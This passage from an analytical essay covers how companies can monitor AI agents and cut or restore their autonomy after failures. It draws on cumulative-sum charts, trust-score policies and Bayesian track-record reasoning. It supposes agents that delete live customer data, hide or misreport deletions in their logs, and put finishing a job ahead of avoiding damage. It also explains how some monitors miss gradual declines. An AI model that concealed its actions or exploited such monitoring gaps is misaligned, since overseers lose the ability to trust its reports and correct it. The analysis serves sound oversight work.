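2. After each task, add a score that reflects which rate the result fits better. A failure is twice as likely at the worse rate, so it adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693. A success is slightly less likely at the worse rate, so it adds ln(0.98/0.99), which subtracts 0.010.
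3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, here 2.

If X is the running total after task t, and W is the score for that task, the whole procedure is

X_t = max(0, X_{t−1} + W_t).

When the total reaches the limit of 2, the results of some recent run of tasks are at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely at a 2% failure rate as at 1%.

Now suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure and then fails three times within ten tasks:

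| What happens | Score afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 successes | 0 |
| First failure | 0.69 |
| Three successes | 0.66 |
| Second failure | 1.36 |
| Four successes | 1.32 |
| Third failure | 2.01, alarm |

The agent's lifetime failure rate is still 0.03%, so a rule based on that average would not trigger a cut. The chart raises an alarm because step 3 prevents past successes from offsetting new failures. Without that step, the 10,000 successes would have pushed the total down to about −100, and the agent could then have failed nearly 150 times in a row before the alarm.

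Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, make the same criticism of a popular chart for surgeons that compares expected with actual deaths. The chart can "build up credit" during a good period and then take too long to show that results have got worse.

Although an agent gets no credit for 10,000 good tasks, its record helps to set the acceptable rate in step 1. An agent with such a record probably fails much less than 1% of the time. If the company tests 0.1% against 0.2% instead, three failures within about 80 tasks will raise the alarm. A good record should therefore make the company quicker to notice a change.

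The limit determines how often the company gets false alarms. With a limit of 2, an agent that fails 1% of the time will trigger a false alarm about once every 2,000 tasks. If its failure rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after about 350 tasks on average, and at 10% it comes after about 40. A higher limit would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection. Steiner and Woodall, who simulated the same two rates for surgical deaths, used a limit of 1.7, which gives a false alarm roughly every 1,300 patients.

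### What surgeons' charts teach

Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, applied the method to 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They set the limit at 4.5, so that a false alarm would occur about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take 215 patients on average to raise an alarm. A chart based on the difference between expected and actual deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485.

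Even 215 patients is a long wait for an alarm. About 6.6% of the centre's patients died within 30 days, so roughly ten more people than expected would die before it went off. A chart like this can show that a surgeon or an agent has got worse, but it is no substitute for investigating a worrying death when it happens.

Steiner and colleagues also had to adjust for how sick each patient was. In their chart, the death of a patient in the lowest-risk group adds 0.67, but the death of a patient with a high risk score of 50 adds only 0.26. Without this adjustment, trainee surgeons looked unusually good on the chart and one experienced surgeon looked unusually bad. The trainees had been given easier cases, and both alarms disappeared after the adjustment.

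Companies will face this problem whenever they give an agent harder work. An agent that moves from updating libraries to redesigning databases may fail more often even if it is as capable as before, and a chart that doesn't account for task difficulty will raise a false alarm. The company therefore needs a risk estimate for each task, and the agent shouldn't supply it. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who rate their own patients' risk can inflate it, knowingly or not, until they always seem to do better than expected.

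The method can also include near misses. *Monitoring paired binary surgical outcomes using cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 1999) studied 104 heart operations on newborn babies and counted a near miss when the surgeon had to put the baby back on the heart-lung machine. Near misses were worth tracking because the odds of death were about ten times higher for these babies. A combined chart of near misses and deaths raised an alarm at patient 55, while the part that tracked deaths reached its own limit at patient 59. A gain of four patients in a single series isn't strong evidence, but the false alarm rate was low, at about one in every 284 operations.

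Hospitals still use such charts, and researchers continue to develop them (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*). But somebody always notices a death, whereas many of an agent's failures stay hidden, and a chart can only count the ones people find. If engineers find a tenth of the failures, a rise in the true rate from 10% to 20% will look like a rise from 1% to 2%. The chart therefore depends on random audits, and if the company runs fewer audits, it has to lower the acceptable rate to match.

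Kumar and colleagues use a cumulative sum differently, to detect trouble while an agent is still working on a task. After each step, their monitor adds a score based on signs such as repeated actions, long reasoning and phrases like "not working". It caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm on 6.6% of successful tasks. It mostly missed failures that happened quickly and showed few of these signs.

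Such an alarm justifies pausing the task and asking for help, but it is usually a bad reason to cut the agent's autonomy. The agent in the study failed about a fifth of its tasks, so most alarms were correct. If a more reliable agent failed 1% of the time and the monitor worked equally well, then in 1,000 tasks the monitor would catch about 4 of the 10 failures and raise about 65 false alarms. The monitor also needs new settings when the agent changes. Kumar and colleagues found that false alarms tripled when a stronger model did the planning.

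### A rule that cuts quickly and restores slowly

The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, combines several measurements into one score and changes an agent's autonomy when the score moves. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, describe the rule in full and test it in a simulation. At regular intervals, the policy calculates a readiness score:

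readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each of the three inputs lies between 0 and 1. Software estimates the "trust" score from the agent's behaviour, so it is closer to warranted confidence than to anyone's attitude. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six bands, which correspond to autonomy levels 0 to 5.

The policy then applies the first of these rules that fits:

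1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, cut the agent at once to the level that its new readiness supports, unless it is already at or below that level.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, count one good interval. After three in a row, raise the agent by one level and start counting again.
3. Otherwise, leave the level alone and set the count back to zero.

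For example, an agent at level 3 with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a readiness of 0.535. After an incident, trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.58 and risk rises to 0.70. Readiness falls to 0.234, and the agent drops straight to level 1. To get back to level 2, it needs a readiness of at least 0.40 for three intervals in a row. To get back to level 3, it then needs 0.55 for three more, which is higher than its readiness before the incident.

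Two agents with the same readings can therefore have different levels of autonomy because their histories differ. Shihab and colleagues constructed histories to test this and found agents in identical condition three levels apart. An engineer can't infer an agent's current condition from the fact that it is at level 3.

The simulation used 100 artificial sequences of readings, each 100 intervals long. Readiness stayed fairly steady until interval 40, then dropped sharply, and began to recover at interval 60. Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move an agent either up or down, and with versions of TRAP that used only trust or only risk.

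| Rule | Intervals before the first cut | Intervals from the start of recovery to the first restoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 |
| Symmetric | 2.0 | 17.1 |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 |

The version that used only risk restored autonomy quickly, but 24% of its increases came while the agent was still degraded. TRAP and the symmetric rule made no increases during that period.

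TRAP is meant to restore autonomy slowly, yet it started restoring it sooner than the symmetric rule, probably because it sometimes cuts deeper. When readiness ends up just below a cut-off, TRAP drops the agent to the lower band, while the symmetric rule leaves it one level higher, where the next step up requires more readiness. This fits the detailed results, in which the two rules began restoring at the same time in 65 of 99 sequences and TRAP began earlier in the other 34. The measure covers only the first step up, so it doesn't show that agents under TRAP got back to their old level sooner. Of the increases made during recovery, 55.5% under TRAP came while the trust reading was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

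TRAP did much worse when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals of trouble the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported:

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric | No changes at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
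| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP was about as protective as a policy that never changed anything. Its rule responds to drops of more than 0.10, so it will never respond to a decline that is slow enough, however large the total. Readiness fell by about 0.3 in total, or about 0.06 per interval when the decline took five intervals. TRAP cut autonomy in only 4 of the 100 sequences with a five-interval decline and in none of those with a longer one.

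TRAP's flaw is that it compares readiness with the previous interval instead of a fixed standard. Steiner and colleagues point to a similar weakness in surgical charts that keep updating their estimate of normal performance. These charts can miss small, gradual changes.

All of these results come from synthetic data, produced by a random number generator following a script. No AI agent took part, and the autonomy levels carried no actual permissions. Shihab and colleagues measured excess autonomy against the readiness score itself, so the simulation can't show whether a cut would have prevented any harm. They tried thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for a sharp drop, but the choice didn't affect how soon TRAP cut autonomy or began to restore it, because the simulated drops were so large. Requiring more evidence for an increase did delay restoration, which began after 9.5 intervals when TRAP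 required two good intervals in a row and after 11.7 when it required four.

The rule would miss a gradual decline in a real agent too, because any agent whose readiness fell by less than 0.10 at a time would keep its level. It could also miss a single incident. Trust has a weight of 0.5, so a failure that affects only the trust reading has to lower it by more than 0.20 to trigger a cut. If the software treats the deleted customer records as one failure among thousands of successes, the reading will hardly move.

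### One trigger for events and one for drift

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger to TRAP that would cut autonomy whenever readiness is too low, however slowly it fell. They haven't tested this, but the reasoning is sound, and it also applies to rules that don't use a readiness score. The invented company could respond at once to severe damage, an attempt at a forbidden act, or a near miss that could have done irreversible harm. It could also keep a cumulative sum of the ordinary failures that its audits find. The deleted records would trigger the immediate response, while a new model's tendency to make small mistakes twice as often would eventually show up in the cumulative sum.

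The company can sometimes cut autonomy before a failure occurs in live work. *Soei* (2026) proposes a scheme in which coding agents lose autonomy automatically if a measure of quality crosses its threshold, either in production or when someone reruns a set of earlier test tasks. A company could rerun such tasks whenever the supplier changes the model, and so detect some declines before the new model handles customer data.

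*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also has the system cut autonomy automatically when quality falls, although only a person can authorise an increase. This makes sense as long as an unnecessary cut does less harm than a missed one. That is usually true for deletions, where a mistake may be permanent, but the network agents Malik describes are a harder case because a fault can spread while an engineer is reading the plan.

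Two triggers will produce more false alarms than one. At 50 tasks a day, the chart in the example would raise a false alarm about every 40 working days. If engineers then had to approve every plan for a week, at ten minutes each, they would spend about 42 hours. Averaged over the 40 days between false alarms, that is about an eighth of one engineer's time. The company may be able to spare that much for a week of closer review, but not the time a long suspension would take.

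None of these triggers identifies the cause. Steiner and colleagues say their chart can only show that more patients have died than expected, and that an independent assessor then has to find out why. The cause can be even harder to find when several AI agents work together. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier research that identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step that went wrong in only 14.2%.

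A company may therefore leave a dangerous agent running for weeks if it waits for a full explanation, or restrict an agent for a person's mistake if it assumes the worst. A provisional cut avoids this choice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could work for an agent that trades securities. If monitoring suggests that outside text has corrupted the agent's instructions, the agent temporarily loses permission to carry out trades, without anyone first having to prove that it is compromised. It can still analyse securities and propose orders of up to $1,000, but somebody else has to authorise them.

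The invented company could do the same on the morning after the deletion. The agent would keep writing clean-up plans, and an engineer would approve each one before it ran, whether the fault turned out to lie with the agent, its instructions or the person who labelled the records as unused. The company should also name someone to decide by a fixed date whether to lift, keep or deepen the cut. Otherwise the extra checks may continue for months because nobody has the job of ending them.

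## How much autonomy should be removed, and from which systems?

After a serious failure, a company should usually reduce AI autonomy in the dangerous kind of work enough that a person can stop it in time, and leave most other work alone. The reduction should cover every system that may share the cause, which could be one badly configured agent or every copy of a model. A larger reduction takes up more of reviewers' time, so they may read the dangerous plans less carefully.

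### How far down the ladder

The hypothetical company's agent was at level 3 for low-risk plans when it deleted the customer records. Assuming 50 plans a day and ten minutes to review each, the possible cuts to its autonomy compare as follows.

| Cut | What happens to a dangerous deletion | What happens to the other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step, to level 2 | It goes ahead, and an engineer finds it in the log the next day | It continues at full speed |
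| Two steps, to level 1 | It goes ahead only if an engineer misses it | It waits for more than eight hours of review a day |
| Full suspension | The agent can't carry it out | It stops, or people do it by hand |

Reducing a system's autonomy by one step suits mistakes that the company can undo the next morning. It does almost nothing to prevent permanent damage, because the engineer reads about a deletion only after the records are gone.

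The company could instead drop the agent straight to the highest level that the current evidence supports, as the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy does with its readiness score. That level differs from one kind of plan to another. Reviewing a plan before it runs is worth the cost if

p × c × L > r,

where p is the chance that the plan would do serious damage, c is the share of dangerous plans that reviewers catch, L is the loss and r is the cost of the review. Suppose ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $17 and engineers catch 80% of dangerous plans. If a bad deletion would cost $500,000, review pays when more than about 1 deletion in 24,000 is dangerous. If a bad library update would cost $500, review pays only when more than about 1 update in 24 is.

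Nobody knows p precisely, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, so a rough estimate is often enough. By this calculation, the company should have been reviewing deletions all along, since 5,000 clean tasks could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. The company misclassified those plans as low-risk, whatever was wrong with the agent.

Full suspension makes sense when the company can't tell which plans are dangerous, for example because the agent has left actions out of its log or an attacker may be steering it. But it is harder to carry out than it sounds. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an agent's work can continue after the agent is shut down. If the agent has scheduled a clean-up for midnight and an engineer shuts the agent down at five, the clean-up may still run.

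In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew the agent's authority at the source. It failed once the service that would have carried it out also refused requests based on the old authority. Shutting down everything the agent has used can interrupt legitimate work, because another team may be using the same background process with its own valid permission.

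*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, recommends narrowing an agent's permissions when stopping it completely would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on the terms in advance, which seems wise because people rarely write good rules right after an incident.

### Multiplying a trust score

Some systems use a formula to decide how much autonomy to remove. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and approves or refuses every action the agent requests. The software keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent, starting at 0.8. An anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Both refused requests and completed actions with suspicious results count as anomalies.

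| Event | Trust score | What the agent loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.80 | Nothing |
| First anomaly | 0.56 | Permissions that require a higher score |
| Second anomaly | 0.39 | All write access |
| Third anomaly | 0.27 | All permissions, and the system isolates it |

A single anomaly can be enough to bar an agent from the most dangerous actions. In a sample policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a new agent loses that permission after one anomaly.

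Getting it back takes much longer than losing it. The gap between the score and 1 is 0.20 at the start and 0.44 after one anomaly, and each normal outcome multiplies it by 0.99. The agent is back at 0.8 after n normal outcomes, where

0.44 × 0.99^n = 0.20, so n = ln(0.20/0.44) / ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5.

It therefore takes 79 normal outcomes to undo one anomaly. AGENTCAP works with single tool calls, and one clean-up could involve dozens of them. If each call counts as an outcome, an agent might regain permission to send money in an afternoon.

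The formula can also be harsh on a clumsy agent. If a share p of an agent's outcomes are anomalies and no threshold intervenes, its average score settles at

0.01(1 − p) / (0.01 + 0.29p),

which is 0.77 when p is 1% and 0.39 when p is 5%. An agent that requests something forbidden once in every 20 calls will therefore lose its write access sooner or later, even if AGENTCAP blocks every one of those requests. That is a sensible response to an agent that is looking for gaps in the rules, but not to one that keeps forgetting to check a balance before it makes a payment.

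Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings, varying the starting score, the penalty, the speed of recovery and the two thresholds one at a time. The system isolated the misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies, and it approved the legitimate request in every trial. The tests therefore give no reason to prefer a multiplier of 0.7 to one of 0.9 or 0.5.

A company has to choose these numbers by deciding how many anomalies it can tolerate. For instance, isolating a new agent after a single anomaly would require a penalty of more than 62.5% of its score.

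### Subtracting penalties

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes subtracting penalties instead. Its scheme rates the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks, such as a program that recommends antenna settings. Each tool starts with 100 points. In one example, a tool loses 18 points when a faulty update makes its recommendations drift from the approved settings, and another 10 when network performance then falls. If both problems follow from the same action within 60 seconds, only the larger penalty counts.

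This rule is meant to stop one misconfiguration from driving the score to zero. That is reasonable when a single small fault sets off several alarms, because the number of alarms is then a poor measure of how bad the fault is. In a simulation, the rule reduced the share of tools that wrongly lost all access from 4.1% to 1.8%.

Limiting the penalty for a single event is a fault when that event is enough to show that a tool is dangerous. With the default weights, no single penalty can exceed 30 points. A tool with a perfect score would therefore keep at least 70 points after one incident, however severe, and closer monitoring starts only when the score falls below 70.

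Even a tool that falls much further loses its powers slowly. The scheme must monitor a trusted tool more closely for at least 24 hours, with its write access intact, before restricting it, and must wait another four hours before removing all access. In the simulation, agents call each tool twice a minute, so 24 hours allows 2,880 more calls. Operators can skip the wait by changing the thresholds, but the scheme doesn't do this automatically. Oddly, it can revoke a new tool's access at once for a critical violation, but not a trusted tool's, although the damage would be the same.

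Neither formula would handle the deletion of the customer records well. AGENTCAP applies the same penalty whether an agent requests the wrong file or destroys a database, and the agent keeps most of its write access after the first anomaly. Sharma and colleagues' scheme distinguishes small problems from large ones but limits the penalty for a large one. A better rule would count several alarms from one cause as one failure and decide how much autonomy to remove based on the worst harm that failure could have done.

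### Which systems may share the fault

A company can cut autonomy for one kind of task, one running copy of an agent, every copy of the same model version, or every system from the same developer. The choice should depend on which of these share the cause of the incident.

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a flaw in the model affects all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model each judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent: 4.7 to 18.6 times as often for Claude models, and 3.5 times as often for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of this overlap is expected, because some cases are hard for everyone.

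In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent pass its work to another. When both agents ran the same small open model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. That figure overstates the effect of sharing a model, because the second agent can inherit the first one's mistake. The figure was still 79% when the first agent ran a model from another company.

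The same experiment gives little support to suspending everything from one developer. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between the two agents' failures, but using a model from a different company did not weaken it further. A failure in one model may therefore be about as informative about a rival's model as about another model from the same developer. A wider suspension makes sense if the doubt concerns the developer itself. If the developer had misreported its safety tests, for example, the company using its systems would have to question every system it had accepted based on those tests, much as regulators had reason to question Cruise's other reports.

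Incidents can also have causes outside the model's weights, such as an agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a test of agents whose memory still contained withdrawn policies. All nine models took unsafe actions as a result, in 15% to 60% of cases, and more capable models did no better. Replacing the model would leave the old policy in memory, where the next model could follow it.

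Sometimes the fault may lie in the software around the model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent, OpenClaw, deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She thought the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. If she was right, any agent running on the same software could lose an instruction in the same way.

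| Suspected cause | Systems to restrict |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gave an agent the wrong permission | That agent, and any others with the same settings |
| A document was out of date | Every agent that reads the document, whatever its model |
| The software lost an instruction | Every agent on that software, for long tasks |
| The model ignores signs that data are in use | Every copy of that model version, for tasks that can destroy data |

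On the first day, the company usually doesn't know which row applies. It is then safest to remove autonomy from many copies of the agent, but only for the few tasks where the flaw could do serious damage. Another copy that has the same flaw and can delete live data is as dangerous as the first, while an agent that only drafts documentation can do little damage even if it has the flaw.

The same question of shared causes applies to AI reviewers. After a failure in Chen's password game, some reviewers checked only the culprit, while others checked the whole team.

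### Circuit breakers for one kind of work

Malik calls the rules that demote the network agents "circuit breakers", the name of the household device that cuts power to one circuit and leaves the others on. Each category of incident has its own breaker, and another covers the whole system.

The category breaker saves a lot of review time. If 10 of the hypothetical agent's 50 daily low-risk plans delete something, reviewing only those 10 takes 100 minutes a day, compared with 500 for all 50.

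Its weakness is that the categories may not match the cause. If the agent deleted the records because it misread dates, it may also send invoices on the wrong day, and a breaker for clean-ups would not stop that. The system-wide breaker helps only if enough failures appear in several categories at once, which is unlikely with rare, serious mistakes. Engineers still have to ask what else the cause could affect.

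Malik also requires several separate runs of a model to agree before the agents make a critical decision. The evidence on shared errors suggests that agreement is worth much less when all the runs use the same model, so a company shouldn't treat it as a reason to remove less autonomy.

Sometimes the fault is in a component that an agent uses. *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate trust scores for each agent and each skill, a packaged capability that agents can share. The system rejects a skill whose score is too low, but it bars the agent that submitted the skill only if the agent's own score, a moving average, is also too low. The hypothetical company could likewise remove a faulty clean-up tool without restricting agents that never use it.

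A fault can also spread through agents and tools that rely on each other's results. Sharma and colleagues pass half of a tool's penalty on to the tools that depend directly on it, a quarter to the tools that depend on those, and an eighth to the next level. In their simulation, this caught 92% of the affected tools, but 32% of the restrictions were unnecessary. They argue that restricting too much is better than restricting too little, because a restricted tool can still read data and alternatives remain available. That is a good argument where alternatives exist, but often the only one is an engineer who is already busy.

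### The cost of cutting too much

Reviewers' time is limited, so a wider cut in autonomy leaves them less time for each decision. Suppose the company can spare one engineer for three hours a day. If only the 10 deletions need approval, the engineer has 18 minutes for each. If all 50 plans need approval, the engineer has less than four minutes for each, and a dangerous deletion gets the same hurried review as a change to a button. The wider cut could therefore let more dangerous deletions through.

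The company may not notice, because the log will still show that a person approved every plan. It could watch for hurried approvals by recording how long reviewers spend on each plan and how often they reject one, or by occasionally inserting a plan with a known fault.

Delay can also do damage. If security updates have to wait in the same queue as clean-ups, known holes stay open longer. In the cloud network, engineers are much slower than the agents, so returning every repair to them because of one bad category could make outages much longer.

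People may also do the work worse than the agent. Suppose engineers who clean up files by hand destroy live data once in 2,000 times, and the agent does so once in 5,000 even with its flaw. Suspending the agent would then make such losses two and a half times as common. Many companies don't know how often their own staff make this mistake. The forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues also suggest that people will stop using a machine after seeing it err, even when the human alternative is worse. Requiring an engineer's approval avoids part of this problem, because the agent still does the work and the engineer only has to catch its mistakes.

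If the work is handed to a different agent, the replacement may have similar weaknesses. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had AI agents write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Shared failures could be measured for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Using a different coding agent did not eliminate shared failures either.

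*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates predict. Tieman and Markou built groups of five models that differed as much as possible in how their responses were structured, and these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This gain is useful but far too small to justify giving a replacement agent level 3 on its first day. The replacement should start under the same approval rule as the agent it replaces, and it needs its own test on the kind of clean-up that went wrong.

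### What to do about the deleted records

The morning after the deletion, the company should first cancel any clean-ups its agents have already scheduled and check that the database refuses them. It should then lower every plan that deletes live data from level 3 to level 1, for every agent that shares the original agent's model version or clean-up instructions. This takes 100 minutes of review a day for the original agent, plus the time needed to review the other agents' deletions.

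The other 40 plans can stay at level 3 if the company can easily undo them. An engineer might read five of them at random each day for the first week, in case the fault is more widespread than it seems. If any of the agents has hidden or misreported a deletion, the company should suspend that agent completely, because the engineers can no longer rely on its description of the plans they are approving.

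The company should adjust the restrictions as soon as it learns more. If a colleague had wrongly labelled the records as unused, the company could restrict only the plans that rely on those labels, including plans from agents built on other models. If the agent had seen that the records were in use and deleted them anyway, the restrictions should extend to every task in which that model might put finishing the job ahead of avoiding damage, such as closing customer accounts or shutting down servers.

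## Should one serious failure reset the whole track record?

One serious failure usually should not reset the whole track record. It should count heavily against the agent, but how heavily depends on how much good work came before it and how rarely a sound agent would fail in the same way. A full reset is right when the old record never covered the kind of work that went wrong, or when nobody can trust the record any more. A reset can also be too lenient, because an agent that fails early deserves less confidence than an untested one.

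### A rule from a nuclear reactor

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. It planned to test the software on thousands of realistic simulated demands. If the software failed on one, engineers would have to repair the fault and test again, and somebody had to decide how long the new test should be.

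One proposal, which amounts to a reset, was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright showed that this is sometimes not cautious enough, even though the software gets no credit for its earlier successes.

Their first rule starts from p, the unknown chance that the software fails on a demand. Before the test, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After N demands without a failure, the chance that p is above 1 in 1,000 is

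0.999^(N+1).

This first drops below 1% when N is 4,602, so that many clean demands give 99% confidence that p is low enough. If one of the N demands was a failure, the chance that p is too high becomes

0.999^(N+1) + (N+1) × 0.001 × 0.999^N.

The first term is the probability that software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would handle N + 1 demands without failing, and the second is the probability that it would fail exactly once. Their sum drops below 1% when N is 6,635.

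This rule requires 6,635 demands in total, no matter when the one failure occurs. If the software fails on demand 1,000, it needs another 5,635 clean demands. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more. A reset requires 4,602 in both cases, which is too lenient after the early failure and harsher than this rule after the late one. The two requirements are equal only if the failure occurs on demand 2,033.

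Littlewood and Wright point out another weakness of repeated resets. Any software that sometimes works will eventually pass if the utility keeps repeating the same test, even if nobody repairs anything. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has about a 1% chance of passing each test, and would need about 99,000 demands on average to pass.

### Why a failed test can make the next one longer

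Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule. The first still allows a 1% chance that p is above 1 in 1,000, and it doesn't account for how far above. p could be 1 in 900 or 1 in 2. The operator wants to know whether the software will fail in the coming months or years, so the second rule sets a minimum probability of completing the next m demands without a failure.

After N clean demands, that chance is

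(N+1) / (N+m+1).

After N demands that include one failure, it is

N(N+1) / ((N+m)(N+m+1)).

To compare the two rules, Littlewood and Wright set m at 46 and required a chance of about 99%. That takes 4,602 demands with no failures, or 9,229 in total with one failure. The second formula multiplies two fractions, each about as large as the single fraction in the first, so N has to roughly double to keep the product just as high.

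| Demand on which the software fails | Further clean demands: first rule | Reset | Second rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,634 | 4,602 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 4,602 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,627 |

Under the second rule, a failed test always makes the next one longer than the original, even if the failure came on the last demand. Littlewood and Wright like this because a failure is bad news whenever it happens. That alone isn't a strong reason, since software that fails late has also produced a lot of good evidence. The better reason for the second rule is that it measures what the operator cares about.

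The second rule also lets an organisation seek confidence over a limited period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. A type of airliner may make more than 100 million flights in its lifetime, but might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't justify confidence in its whole lifetime, but they may justify it for the first six months with a small fleet. Operating without failure in those months then helps to justify confidence in the next six. A company could similarly ask whether its agent is likely to complete the next month's work without a serious failure.

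Suppose the hypothetical company's agent deletes the customer records on task 5,001. It would need 1,634 more clean tasks under the first rule and 4,228 under the second, or about 33 and 85 working days at 50 tasks a day. The 4,228 figure is below 4,627 only because the agent had already done more clean tasks than the original test required.

Both figures are based on an acceptable rate of one serious failure in 1,000 tasks, which is too high when a failure destroys customer data. Under the first rule, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 clean tasks, or some 37 years of work. Counting successes would take too long to restore confidence, so the company also needs other evidence.

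Neither rule gives credit for repairs, the most obvious other evidence. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the total failure rate. They cite earlier research in which the contributions of individual faults differed by several orders of magnitude and some were very small, so even a perfect repair may leave the software almost as unreliable as before.

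A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and Littlewood and Wright admit that their rules aren't cautious enough about this. For example, an engineer who tells the agent to copy records before deleting them may cause it to leave customers' data in an insecure folder. The next test would have to repeat the clean-up that went wrong and also include tasks that could reveal such a side effect.

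### How much one failure should count

Littlewood and Wright assume that the assessor knows nothing at the start, so software that fails half the time is as plausible as software that almost never fails. A company usually knows more than that. Suppose its agent is either sound, and fails seriously once in 100,000 tasks on average, or flawed, and does so once in 1,000. Before the agent starts work, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it is flawed.

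Each clean task is very slightly more likely from a sound agent. After 5,000 of them, the odds of a flaw (the chance that the agent is flawed divided by the chance that it is sound) are

(1/9) × (0.999 / 0.99999)^5,000 ≈ 0.00079,

which is a chance of about 0.08%. Then the agent deletes the customer records. A flawed agent is 100 times as likely as a sound one to fail on any given task, so the odds rise a hundredfold to 0.079, and the chance of a flaw becomes about 7%.

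One failure has cancelled most of the agent's good record. It raised the odds of a flaw by a factor of 100, and each clean task lowers those odds by about a tenth of a percent, so it takes some 4,650 clean tasks to offset the failure. The failure is a debit rather than a full reset, because the agent keeps credit for about 350 of its 5,000 clean tasks.

A reset would put the chance of a flaw back at 10%, which is close to the right answer in this case only by coincidence. If the agent had failed after 1,000 clean tasks, the chance of a flaw would be 80%, and a reset would be far too generous. If it had failed after 10,000, the chance would be 0.06%, and a reset would throw away thousands of tasks' worth of good evidence.

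A debit can still justify a cut in autonomy. With a 7% chance of a flaw, the expected rate of serious failure is about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 93,000 just before the incident. Given the earlier estimates of engineers' time and the cost of a bad deletion, reviewing a deletion before it runs is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 24,000. The company should therefore move deletions back to level 1, even though it still thinks the agent is probably sound.

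A failure is much stronger evidence of a flaw if a sound agent would almost never fail that way. Suppose the agent deleted the records and then deliberately removed the deletion from its log. A sound agent might do that once in 10 million tasks and a flawed one once in 1,000. The failure then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 10,000, which raises the probability from 0.08% to about 89%.

| How often a sound agent would do it | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Clean tasks cancelled |
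| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 0.8% | 2,320 |
| Once in 100,000 | 7% | 4,650 |
| Once in 1 million | 44% | 6,970 |
| Once in 10 million | 89% | 9,300 |

If the incident was concealment, 89% is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw, because an agent that hides failures can make its whole record look better than it was. If a flawed agent hides nine failures out of ten, 5,000 apparently clean tasks lower the odds of a flaw by only about a third, while an honest log would have lowered them by a factor of about 140. Under that assumption, the chance of a flaw after the concealment is discovered is 99.9%.

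This calculation doesn't include the amount of damage, so a near miss counts as much as a disaster if a sound agent would be equally unlikely to cause either. In experiments, people forgive harmful choices less readily than errors, and the same calculation justifies this when a sound agent would seldom make the harmful choice.

### How fragile the 7% is

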